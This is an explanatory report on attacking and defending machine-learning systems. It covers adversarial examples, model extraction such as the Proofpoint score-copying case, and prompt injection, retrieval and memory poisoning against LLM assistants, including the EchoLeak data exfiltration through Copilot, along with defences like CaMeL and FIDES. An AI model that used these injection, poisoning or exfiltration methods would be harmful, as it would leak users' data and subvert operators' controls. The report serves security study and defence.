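*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10 with the 8-level limit, the defended models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.47 points. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap was 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

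These averages include many older models. The current leader on RobustBench is only 1.1 points less accurate than the leaderboard's undefended model, but this gap understates how much the defence reduces accuracy, because the undefended model is smaller and was trained without synthetic images.

Bunzel's averages give a rough estimate of when adversarial training is worthwhile. The CIFAR-10 models have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%, while an undefended model would get nearly every attacked image wrong. If all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training reduces the total harm only when attackers send more than about one input in eight. If an error caused by an attacker is 20 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one in 140. A company can make the same calculation with its own figures, and may find the defence worthwhile for detecting fraud but not for sorting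 customer photos.

The defence also protects only against the changes in S. Training against one kind of change can increase the damage from another, as two linear models show. The table gives the largest fall in score that each attack can cause.

| Model | Every feature moves by 0.05 | One feature moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 weights of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 weights of 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

For a claim that scores 0.4, the model with 100 weights fails against many tiny changes but withstands one large change. Training against tiny changes would favour the model with two weights, which fails when an attacker changes one feature a lot. Similarly, if Cylance had trained its model on malware with the game's text attached, the model might still have failed against malware with text from another program.

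*Auto-ART* (2026) describes recent proposals to keep retraining a model as new kinds of attack appear. This would make the defence a recurring expense and leave the model exposed to each new attack until the next retraining.

### Proofs for a stated set of changes

Robust accuracy measures how a model did only against the attacks that testers tried, so its accuracy under the worst permitted attack may be lower. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the model's decision.

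Robustness is easy to prove for the linear model. With 10 weights of 0.1, an attack within the limit of 0.05 can lower the score by at most 0.05, so a claim that scores 0.4 can't pass. For a small neural network, a program can work out, layer by layer, the range of values that each number could take under any permitted change. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, the decision is certified. But these ranges tend to widen with each layer, and a network trained to keep them narrow usually loses accuracy. RobustBench lists a five-layer network from 2020 with an ordinary accuracy of only 44.73%. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and its measured one is 32.64%. The true figure must lie between the two, so it is known to within 0.4 percentage points.

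Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks. The developer trains the model on images with random noise added. In use, the system makes perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each input, classifies all of them and goes with the majority. A small change to the input barely affects the range of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies would go to the winning class, the decision is safe against any change shorter than

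$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The length of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squares of its components. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations under the bell curve. For example, it converts 90% into about 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, and 900 of the 1,000 copies agree. The true share could be lower than 90%, so the system should use a cautious estimate, such as 87%, which gives R = 0.28. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels makes a change of length 1.74, far outside the guarantee. Even a unanimous vote would raise R only to about 0.6. To cover the whole change with 1,000 copies, the developer would need a σ of about 0.7, and that much noise would also hide most of the picture from the model.

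Smoothing also needs 1,000 predictions for each input, where an ordinary model needs one. Like adversarial training, a certificate protects only against the kinds of changes it covers. A proof about slightly altered pixels doesn't protect an antivirus product from an attacker who can add 60 kilobytes of text to a file.

### Checking and cleaning inputs

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that most published defences take one of three approaches: adversarial training, adding a second classifier that tries to detect and reject adversarial inputs, or cleaning each input before the model sees it. The last two appeal to companies because they can be added to a finished model without retraining it.

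An attacker who knows about a second classifier can search for an input that fools both. Cleaning the input can also fail. Some recent methods try to remove the attacker's changes with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. *TARO* (2026) tested two of these methods against an attack that makes broad, smooth changes instead of the usual speckled ones, and both ended with 0.0% robust accuracy. The attack was not bound by the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. The test used only 64 images, so the true figure could be as high as about 5%. The paper's own cleaning method did much better.

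*Keep It Real* (2025) tested a diffusion-based defence on 64 images that the defence classified correctly before the attack. After 100 rounds of attack, its estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. Some of the other 55 may have been misclassified because of randomness in the defence itself. One successful attack on this type of defence took two high-end graphics processors two days, so a weak evaluation may partly reflect limited computing power.

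Limiting what an attacker can change is more dependable than detecting whether he has changed something. If the retailer takes the purchase date from its own records, the fraudster can't alter that feature, and its weight no longer helps him. An antivirus product could ignore text that a scanned program never uses, though this takes some care because harmless installers may also store data at the end of a file. The CERT Coordination Center also advises developers to keep older methods, such as known signatures of malware, alongside machine learning, so that an attacker has to defeat several kinds of test.

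### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

Many defences seem to work only because they disable the tester's attack. Suppose the retailer rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before it reaches the linear model with 100 weights. A very small change to a feature usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the model would appear perfectly robust in the test.

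An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the change as if the model didn't round, then move every feature by 0.05 as before. About half the features cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.1, while the rest don't change. The score therefore still falls by about 0.5, and a claim that scored 0.4 will usually pass.

Researchers call this problem gradient masking. The model's gradient no longer points towards the errors, but the errors are still there. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, by replacing the steps that blocked the gradient with smooth approximations and by averaging over any randomness. Carlini and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed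 defences, including some from before 2018, that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

The problem persists in recent defences. In 2024, two researchers proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", which combines predictions from different layers of the network on noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. It did well against AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) then built an attack specifically for it and tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images, again with the limit of 8 levels.

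| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD prepared on a version that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over the defence's random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

None of these steps required a new idea. Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that would have revealed the problem earlier. They altered the model so that every test image was guaranteed to have an adversarial version within the limit, then repeated the original evaluation. It found adversarial versions of only 60% of the images, so its failure to find more errors in the real defence was weak evidence that the defence was robust.

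*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) showed that the attackers had also made a mistake. The first version of their attack exceeded the limit on image changes, in one example by a factor of ten, so its near-zero result was wrong. The table gives the corrected figures, which still show a weak defence. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that testers save the altered images and use a separate program to measure the changes and run the images through the original model.

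AutoAttack, a standard tool, is still a useful first test. According to *Auto-ART*, a re-examination of more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack found many to be over ten percentage points weaker than their developers had claimed. But AutoAttack can miss weaknesses specific to one design. One model ranked first on RobustBench with a score of 75.28% against AutoAttack, until an attack fitted to its design cut the score to 73.10% and moved it to second place.

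Language models can now do some of the work of fitting an attack to a defence. Carlini and colleagues gave an agent the code of 51 published defences and counted an attack as successful if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the agent broke 11 of them. None of the language models tested cost more than about $4 per defence. Some of the defences may have been running with poor settings, but newer models would probably break more.

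To test its refund model properly, the retailer should give the tester the model's weights, the code for every check, and a list of the features a customer can change. It should then ask the tester for fraudulent claims that pass and still pay out, and have someone else submit them to a copy of the live system to confirm they work.

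## What secrecy protects in a proprietary model

The retailer can give its tester the refund model's weights and keep them from everyone else. This secrecy is a partial defence. An attacker without the weights can't compute exact gradients, but he can still plan an attack by learning about the model from its answers. How much the secrecy slows him down depends on how many queries he can make and how much each answer reveals.

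### Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction means recovering a model, or a close copy of it, from its answers to queries. Suppose the retailer showed customers the score from its linear model, which is a weighted sum of each claim's features. An attacker could submit one claim, then submit it again with a single feature raised by 1. The difference between the two scores is that feature's weight. An attacker who can change ten features could learn every weight he can use with 11 queries, one for the original claim and one for each feature.

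If the retailer reveals only its decision, an attacker can start with an approved claim and a flagged one, submit a claim halfway between them, and keep halving the gap around the point where the decision changes. Ten halvings narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original width. Finding ten such points along different lines takes about 100 queries and reveals the relative sizes of the model's ten weights.

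Some companies also give customers counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would have reversed the decision. For a linear model, the smallest change in Euclidean distance that reaches the boundary is proportional to the weights, so one such explanation can replace all 100 queries.

| What the retailer reveals | Queries to copy 10 weights | Queries to copy 100 weights |
|---|---|---|
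| Exact score | 11 | 101 |
| Decision only | About 100 | About 1,000 |
| Decision and the nearest claim with the opposite result | 1 | 1 |

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that the models behind many commercial prediction services could be copied. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the confidence values that these services returned with each answer were enough to extract linear models and decision trees efficiently. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses counterfactual explanations to copy models built from decision trees, and the copies provably make the same decision as the original on every input. Where customers have a legal right to an explanation, a company can't prevent this kind of copying just by withholding explanations.

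Large neural networks are hard to copy exactly. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that even building a network with identical behaviour can require a prohibitive amount of computation. Attackers usually settle for a surrogate, a model they train using the target's answers to many inputs as labels. They then compare the two models on new inputs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which gave its simulated attacker 500 queries, lists four reasons a copy may be poor: too few queries, an unsuitable type of surrogate, unrepresentative inputs or too little visible output. The owner has some control over the number of queries and the visible output, but the attacker chooses the type of surrogate and the inputs.

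### Why a rough copy is often enough

An attacker who only wants to fool the target doesn't need an accurate copy. In the earlier attack on the linear model, he needed only the signs of the 100 weights to move every feature the right way and lower the score by 0.5. Suppose his surrogate has the right sign for 80 of the weights. Those 80 moves lower the true score by 0.4 and the other 20 raise it by 0.1, so the score still falls by 0.3. A claim that scored 0.25 now passes, even if the surrogate has the wrong size for every weight.

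Separately trained models often rely on the same signs because they learn from similar data. For example, any retailer's model might treat an unusually large claim as a sign of fraud. Vassilev and colleagues report that several studies found overlapping decision boundaries in different models, which would explain why an input that crosses one model's boundary often crosses another's. They also cite evidence that an attack's success depends on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the surrogate is.

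The attacker may therefore be able to prepare an input without querying the target. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used only public models to prepare the pictures that fooled GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Attackers can also use surrogates against models that produce text. According to PromptRiskDB, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the public interfaces of translation services to train a copy of nearly the same quality. Inputs designed on the copy made Google Translate and Systran change chosen words, produce vulgar text and drop sentences.

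### The spam filter that returned its scores

Proofpoint sells software that screens companies' email. Pearce and Landers gave a talk at the DerbyCon security conference on copying the software's scoring system, then published the code in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019). The weakness later received the number CVE-2019-20634 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The filter wrote its scores into each email's headers, lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide. Customers used the scores to see how the filter had rated a message. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that an outsider could also get them by emailing a customer at an address that didn't exist. If the customer hadn't set the filter to reject such mail, the message went on to the customer's own mail server, which bounced it back to the sender with the scores attached.

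PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* describes what the researchers did with the scores:

1. They collected emails and their scores as a training set.
2. The headers contained several scores. Using simple correlations, they chose one called "mlxlogscore", which tracked the others and usually ranged from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer emails.
3. They trained a small neural network to predict that score from the words in an email, ignoring their order.
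4. They searched the copy for influential words. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" went with good scores, while "software", "99" and "unsub" went with bad ones.
5. They used these findings to write malicious emails that received better scores from the real filter.

The researchers needed neither Proofpoint's weights nor its training data, and a crude surrogate that ignored word order was enough to find useful words.

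It is less clear how many of these emails would have reached an inbox. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes them as going undetected. Proofpoint replied that "mlxlogscore" was an interim score that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the scoring engine had no role in detecting malware. It said it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also used a newer engine, which adjusted scores in real time for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the weakness 3.7 out of 10.

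Proofpoint had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and it published no test showing the newer engine resisted copying. But an email with a better interim score may still fail another check, and neither Proofpoint nor PromptRiskDB gives a success rate. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders could learn to raise the score than that they could reliably deliver malicious mail.

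Proofpoint's recommended fix changed the customer's settings, not the model. With recipient verification on, the filter rejected mail to nonexistent addresses before another server could bounce it. Customers could also choose to remove the score headers from all mail, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective.

The optional step also stops an attacker with a mailbox at any customer from reading the scores of test emails he sends himself. Without headers, he could still see which emails arrived, as in the "decision only" row of the table, but he would need more test emails to copy the filter. Neither step helps against someone who has already made a copy. To make his word list useless, Proofpoint would have to change how the filter scores those words.

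### When secrecy slows an attacker down

An attacker who has the weights can compute the whole gradient at once. If he sees only scores, he can estimate it by changing one input number at a time, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so each step of the attack would take 3,073 queries. Vassilev and colleagues report, however, that recent attacks without access to the weights typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and that some use only the model's final decision.

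A rate limit makes those queries slower to collect. At 20 a day, 1,000 queries take 50 days from one account, but only one day from 50. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the ATLAS catalogue, reports that the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax sent more than 16 million queries to Anthropic's Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, then trained their own models on the responses. That is fewer than 700 queries per account on average, so a generous limit on each account might not have stopped them. The figures presumably come from Anthropic, since outsiders can't see its logs. The companies needed far more queries than an attacker would need to fool a classifier, because they were trying to reproduce Claude's abilities.

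Rate limits work better when each query is expensive. To copy ten weights from decisions alone, a fraudster would have to file about 100 refund claims, each for a real purchase, and wait for the results, and staff would probably notice him. A spam filter is easier to probe because test emails cost almost nothing. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and detection of suspicious queries. Neither measure stops an attacker who prepares his inputs entirely on other models.

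Secrecy is weakest when a company puts the model on the attacker's device, as Cylance did with its antivirus product. In another case that MITRE records, researchers from the security firm Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app for Android. Google had encrypted some of the models, but the app had to decrypt them before using them, and the researchers copied them when it did. An attacker with the model files could compute exact gradients.

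In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most business applications don't currently need specially hardened models, because attacks are unlikely or a change elsewhere in the system would stop them more cheaply. One of their examples is an internal model that no customer interacts with, which they consider a less likely target for evasion than a fraud model. Limited access is the internal model's main protection, and would be even if its weights were public. A secret model that answers anyone on the internet lacks this protection. Their argument rests on a simplified cost model, a reading of published research and their own experience, so it can't show how often attackers target such systems. Breach data offer little help, since IBM found similar incident rates for open-source models and models from outside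 vendors but didn't isolate the effect of secrecy.

### Weights compared with a cryptographic key

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a cipher's only secret is its key. A key works well as a secret because its owner can choose it at random and replace it quickly, and because messages encrypted with a good cipher reveal practically nothing about it.

A model's weights have none of these advantages. They depend on the training data, and each answer the model gives reveals something about them. Replacing them means training a new model, which may not help. If the retailer retrains on much the same claims, the new model will probably learn similar decision boundaries, so last year's stolen weights will make an excellent surrogate for this year's model.

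Applied strictly, the principle would require a model that withstands an attacker who has its weights. Current defences fall well short of that, even for small images. A company can still apply the principle to the whole system by assuming that the weights will leak and asking what an attacker could then do. The retailer could rely on its own purchase records, cap the refunds that the model may approve without a clerk, and require a login that it can revoke. These controls would still work after a leak, so keeping the weights secret would make attacks harder, but the retailer wouldn't depend on it.

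### What outside testers can't see

Secrecy also keeps out people who might find a weakness before an attacker does. Customers often have only the supplier's description of a model. Proofpoint's (2026) model card for its threat-detection systems lists their purpose, their intended users and the executives who oversee them. This may help a customer choose a product, but the customer can't use it to check for a backdoor.

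Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who can only send queries miss important failures. Testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and will probably miss a backdoor's trigger. Queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can prove that none remains. Testers also can't tell whether the model refused a harmful request or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

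Testers who have the weights can compute gradients, examine the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it to look for abilities that earlier training only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. This access matters especially for poisoning, because an attacker who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger, and hiding the training data conceals the trigger only from the people looking for it.

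*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on the strengths of queries, which provide concrete evidence about how a particular system behaves, work for any type of model, and carry less risk than deeper access. It treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when testers need more, so it is compatible with the case for deeper access. Queries might be enough to check whether a refund model rejects too many honest customers, for example, but they are a poor way to look for a hidden trigger.

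Suppliers may object that deeper access would expose their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can examine a model without taking a copy away:

- Testers can send their programs to run on the supplier's computers through a restricted interface. They could first develop the programs on a mock model and mock data.
- Testers can work on the supplier's premises in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and has more than 300 of them from about 80 countries.
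- Contracts and professional rules can punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

The paper suggests that these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that a supplier already accepts from its own employees. Employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them. The paper draws this comparison from other industries and doesn't measure leaks from AI audits.

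The restricted interface is also hard to design. Some internal calculations would let a tester reconstruct the weights, so the supplier needs a way to challenge individual requests and someone to settle disputes. A small supplier may find it easier to host one tester for a week under a confidentiality agreement.

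## Prompt injection and poisoned documents in language-model applications

Keeping a model's weights secret does little to protect it if it reads text written by strangers. For example, a retailer might give its refund clerks an assistant built on a large language model that reads customers' emails, searches the company's documents, drafts replies and can send messages. A customer could try to manipulate the assistant without a copy of the model by putting instructions in an email.

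### How an assistant assembles its input

When a clerk asks whether the returns policy covers a claim, the assistant's software builds one long text from several sources:

- The operator's instructions, in which the retailer's developers describe the assistant's job and its tools.
- The clerk's question.
- Retrieved documents. The software searches the company's files for passages related to the question and adds the closest matches, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
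- Stored memory, meaning notes that the system saved from earlier conversations.

The model then outputs either an answer or a request to run a tool, such as a search of the clerk's mailbox. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and gives the whole text back to the model, repeating these steps until the model produces a final answer. A single question can therefore bring in several documents from outside the company.

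The software can mark where each part of the prompt begins, but the marks are only more text. Developers also train models to give the operator's instructions priority, though the right wording can override that training. A program can pass a customer's name to a database in a separate slot whose contents the database never runs as a command, but a language model has no such slot. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft says that traditional input checks are insufficient because the model can't tell a user's input from outside content.

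The model can only request an action, however. The software around it controls whether the action happens, so a developer can still enforce limits there.

### Where planted text enters and how long it lasts

| Attack | Where the text enters | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The attacker's own message to the assistant | Usually one conversation |
| Indirect injection | An email, web page or file that the assistant reads for somebody else | Usually one conversation, but it can recur whenever the assistant reads the item |
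| Poisoned retrieval | The collection of documents that the assistant searches | Until someone removes the document |
| Poisoned memory | A note saved from an earlier conversation | Until someone deletes the note, even if the original document has gone |

Prompt injection and document poisoning overlap. An email with hidden instructions is also a poisoned document if the assistant searches the mailbox it is in. But a poisoned document needn't contain any instructions. If somebody plants a page stating that customers may return electronics after two years, the assistant may repeat it as company policy, and a filter that looks for instructions won't catch it.

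Unlike poisoned training data, planted text does not change the model's weights, so the company can repair the assistant by deleting the text if it can find every copy.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, showed that an attacker can change a system's answer to a question by planting a few texts in its database. One of their databases held 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. For each of 100 factual questions, they chose a wrong answer and planted five texts supporting that answer. The system retrieved five texts per question and passed them to Google's PaLM 2, which gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The simulated attacker couldn't read the database or query either the search component or the model.

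A planted text has to rank among the closest matches for the question and lead the model to give the wrong answer. Texts that met only one condition were less effective. When the researchers planted copies of the question alone, the system retrieved them all but gave the wrong answer only 3% of the time. When they planted only false passages, the system retrieved about half of them and the attack succeeded on 69% of the questions.

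The five texts made up about 0.0002% of the database, but that share hardly matters because the model reads only the passages retrieved. In the main experiment, 96% of the planted texts were retrieved, so on average nearly all five passages the model read came from the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the method works only if the retrieved passages include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. That condition is easier to meet for an obscure returns rule, which may appear in one document, than for a fact that hundreds of pages repeat. Later attacks relaxed the condition, including one described in *Architecture Matters* (2026) that plants a single text per question.

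PaLM 2 is long out of date, but newer models were also vulnerable in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which tried 15 attack scenarios on five models, including some that were current early that year. The attacks succeeded in seven scenarios against GPT-5.3 (46.7%), nine against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (60%) and 14 against Llama 4 (93.3%). With so few scenarios, the true rate for GPT-5.3 could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 73%, so the test can't rank it against Claude. The order also depends on the measure, since Claude's answers broke safety rules in one scenario and GPT-5.3's in five. These success rates can't be compared directly with the 97% in *PoisonedRAG* because the attacks differed.

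### False memories

Many assistants save notes about their users. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models systems that write to memory after a session, from a record that includes the tools' output, and read from memory before the next session. If a clerk uses such an assistant to read email, a sentence in a customer's message can therefore be saved as a note about the clerk's preferences, and the assistant may later treat it as something the clerk said.

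For the attack to work, the system must store the false note, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{stored})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{stored})\times P(\text{used}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

If these chances are 95%, 80% and 75%, the attack has a 57% chance of succeeding in the next relevant conversation. A stored note can also take effect in later ones, so a single document has about an 89% chance of working at least once in three conversations, if they are independent.

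Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested these steps with 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories meant to change how an assistant uses its tools. The paper reports 60–89% for the later steps, but applies this range to retrieval in one place and to actions after retrieval in another. Across all the steps, the attacker got the intended behaviour in 41% to 74% of conversation tests, depending on the model, and in up to 66% of tests in which the assistant did a task related to the false memory.

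The agents in those tests worked in a simulated environment. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, reported to plant its text over 95% of the time, was also evaluated largely in idealised or controlled settings. In practice, the agent's existing notes may compete with the planted one, or the user may notice it.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that systems which save and recall notes more freely do better on long tasks but are easier to poison, and that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory. A company that lets its software remember more for convenience therefore can't rely on its injection filter alone. Recording where each note came from would help, because the software could then refuse to treat a line from a customer's email as an employee's preference.

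Memory poisoning is also used in practice, though so far mainly for advertising. Microsoft's security researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that tried to make assistants remember a business as a trusted source. The prompts came from 31 ordinary companies, which had hidden them behind buttons offering to summarise a page. The researchers counted attempts but did not report how many succeeded. Clicking such a button puts the prompt into the user's own message, so a defence that treats only outside documents as untrusted would not block it.

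### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this data by sending an employee one email. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse the flaw in *EchoLeak* using public information, without reproducing the attack.

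The design relied on four assumptions, all of which failed:

- Copilot could safely read an outsider's email alongside internal files.
- A classifier would recognise an email containing instructions for the model. The researchers' email read like ordinary business correspondence, and the classifier let it through.
- A filter would remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It missed some ways of writing a link.
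- The chat page could safely load images from a list of approved addresses. One approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites on request, so it could pass data on to an attacker.

When an employee asked Copilot a question, it might retrieve the attacker's email together with confidential material. The model then wrote some of that material into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out. Ravia calls this a "zero-click" flaw because nobody had to open a link, though the employee had to ask Copilot something that brought up the email.

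Anything in Copilot's context could leak this way, including the conversation, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and the names of the user and the company. The attacker could tell the model to pick out the most sensitive item in that context, but couldn't download all the company's files at once.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some answers, and that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming content. Excluding outside messages makes Copilot somewhat less useful, because employees sometimes need the information in them.

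Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so EchoLeak is evidence of a severe weakness but not of theft. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar earlier flaw, found in Copilot in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The attack required the user to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. The fix closed that route, but Copilot still combined private data, outside text and a way to send data out.

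*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related flaw, called ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. A crafted email could make the tool send inbox data to an attacker's address. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring only its own computers might not have detected it.

### Filters and further training

Microsoft (2025) divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Probabilistic defences include operator instructions that warn the model about outside text, markings that help it recognise such text, classifiers that look for injected commands, and further training that teaches the model to ignore commands in documents.

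These measures are fairly easy to add and can stop many attacks. In tests by Costa and colleagues, 152 injections succeeded against an undefended assistant, but only 20 did when the model first discarded the tools it didn't need for the task. However, that test used a fixed attack. *CARI* (2026) notes that defences which seem effective against fixed attacks may fail against attackers who adapt to them, as defended image classifiers did. Pulipaka and colleagues reached the same conclusion about defences for memory, whose effectiveness also varied between models.

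An attacker can get past a filter by trying repeatedly, even without adapting. If a filter stops 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A stricter filter will block more legitimate mail. If the retailer receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, even a 0.5% false alarm rate would give its staff 50 messages to check.

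For these reasons, Microsoft says it designs its systems to limit the damage from injections that succeed, rather than depending on blocking every one.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes it as a refinement of the programmer Simon Willison's two-model pattern. In that pattern, one model plans the work and requests tools but never reads untrusted data, while a second model, which can't use tools, reads that data. In CaMeL, the planning model writes its plan as a program, and the system labels each piece of data with its origin.

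Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to summarise a customer's latest email and send the summary to the claims manager. A system built this way would work roughly as follows:

1. The planner sees only the clerk's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the reader summarise it and sends the result to the manager.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the email under a name such as "email_1" and labels it as untrusted. The planner never sees the contents.
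3. The reader summarises the email, and the summary inherits the label.
4. Before sending the summary, the software checks the company's rules on who may receive such data.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the clerk's inbox to another address, the reader may try to follow it, but it has no tool for sending anything and the program contains no such step. Untrusted text therefore can't determine which actions the system takes. The labels also prevent data from going where the rules forbid, as long as the labels and rules are correct.

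Labels combine by simple rules. Write T for trusted and U for untrusted, and let ⊔ stand for combining two pieces of data:

$$T\sqcup U=U$$

One untrusted source is enough to make the result untrusted. For confidentiality, a label can list the people allowed to read something, and a combination may go only to people on both lists. Suppose the customer, the clerk and the manager may all read an email, but only the clerk and the manager may read an internal note about suspected fraud:

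$$\{\text{customer, clerk, manager}\}\cap\{\text{clerk, manager}\}=\{\text{clerk, manager}\}$$

A summary of both can go to the manager, but the software will refuse to send it to the customer.

### How many tasks the assistant can still do

Costa and colleagues measured how much such limits reduce task completion, using FIDES, their own system based on the same ideas as CaMeL. Its planner may read untrusted text if it has to, but once it has, the software blocks certain actions specified by its rules. They used AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o without attacks.

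| Environment | Ordinary assistant, no rules | Ordinary assistant with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average across the four environments, the unprotected assistant completed 84% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50%. With rules added, the ordinary assistant completed only 42%, because it read untrusted text early and then lost permission to act.

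Some failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the names of stored items or made unnecessary requests. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons better, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and a newer model might complete more. Other failures came from the security rules, and a better model would not fix them. Many banking tasks asked the assistant to open a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker wants it to do with a planted file.

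With the rules on, the researchers counted no successful attacks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three against FIDES, but the researchers excluded them after reviewing them by hand. Exclusions across the systems they tested included actions that were blocked but still counted, messages that the rules permitted, and altered text that caused no forbidden action. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the researchers' rules, but an attacker might still gain something from a permitted message.

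### What these designs leave unprotected

The content of an answer can still be wrong. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the reader produce an empty summary. In the retailer's case, a customer could make the reader report proof of a return that never happened, and the software would pass this false summary to the manager. False documents like those in *PoisonedRAG* would also still work, because a label records where a statement came from, not whether it is true.

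Sometimes the planner needs information from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the reader's answer to yes or no, so the answer cannot contain an instruction. An attacker can still control which answer the reader gives, and a false yes may put a meeting in someone's calendar. *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that systems of this type often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that a reviewer should examine those exceptions most closely.

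FIDES also treats the user's messages as trusted. A prompt hidden behind a summary button arrives as a user's message, so FIDES would treat it as trusted too unless the software recorded that the user hadn't typed it.

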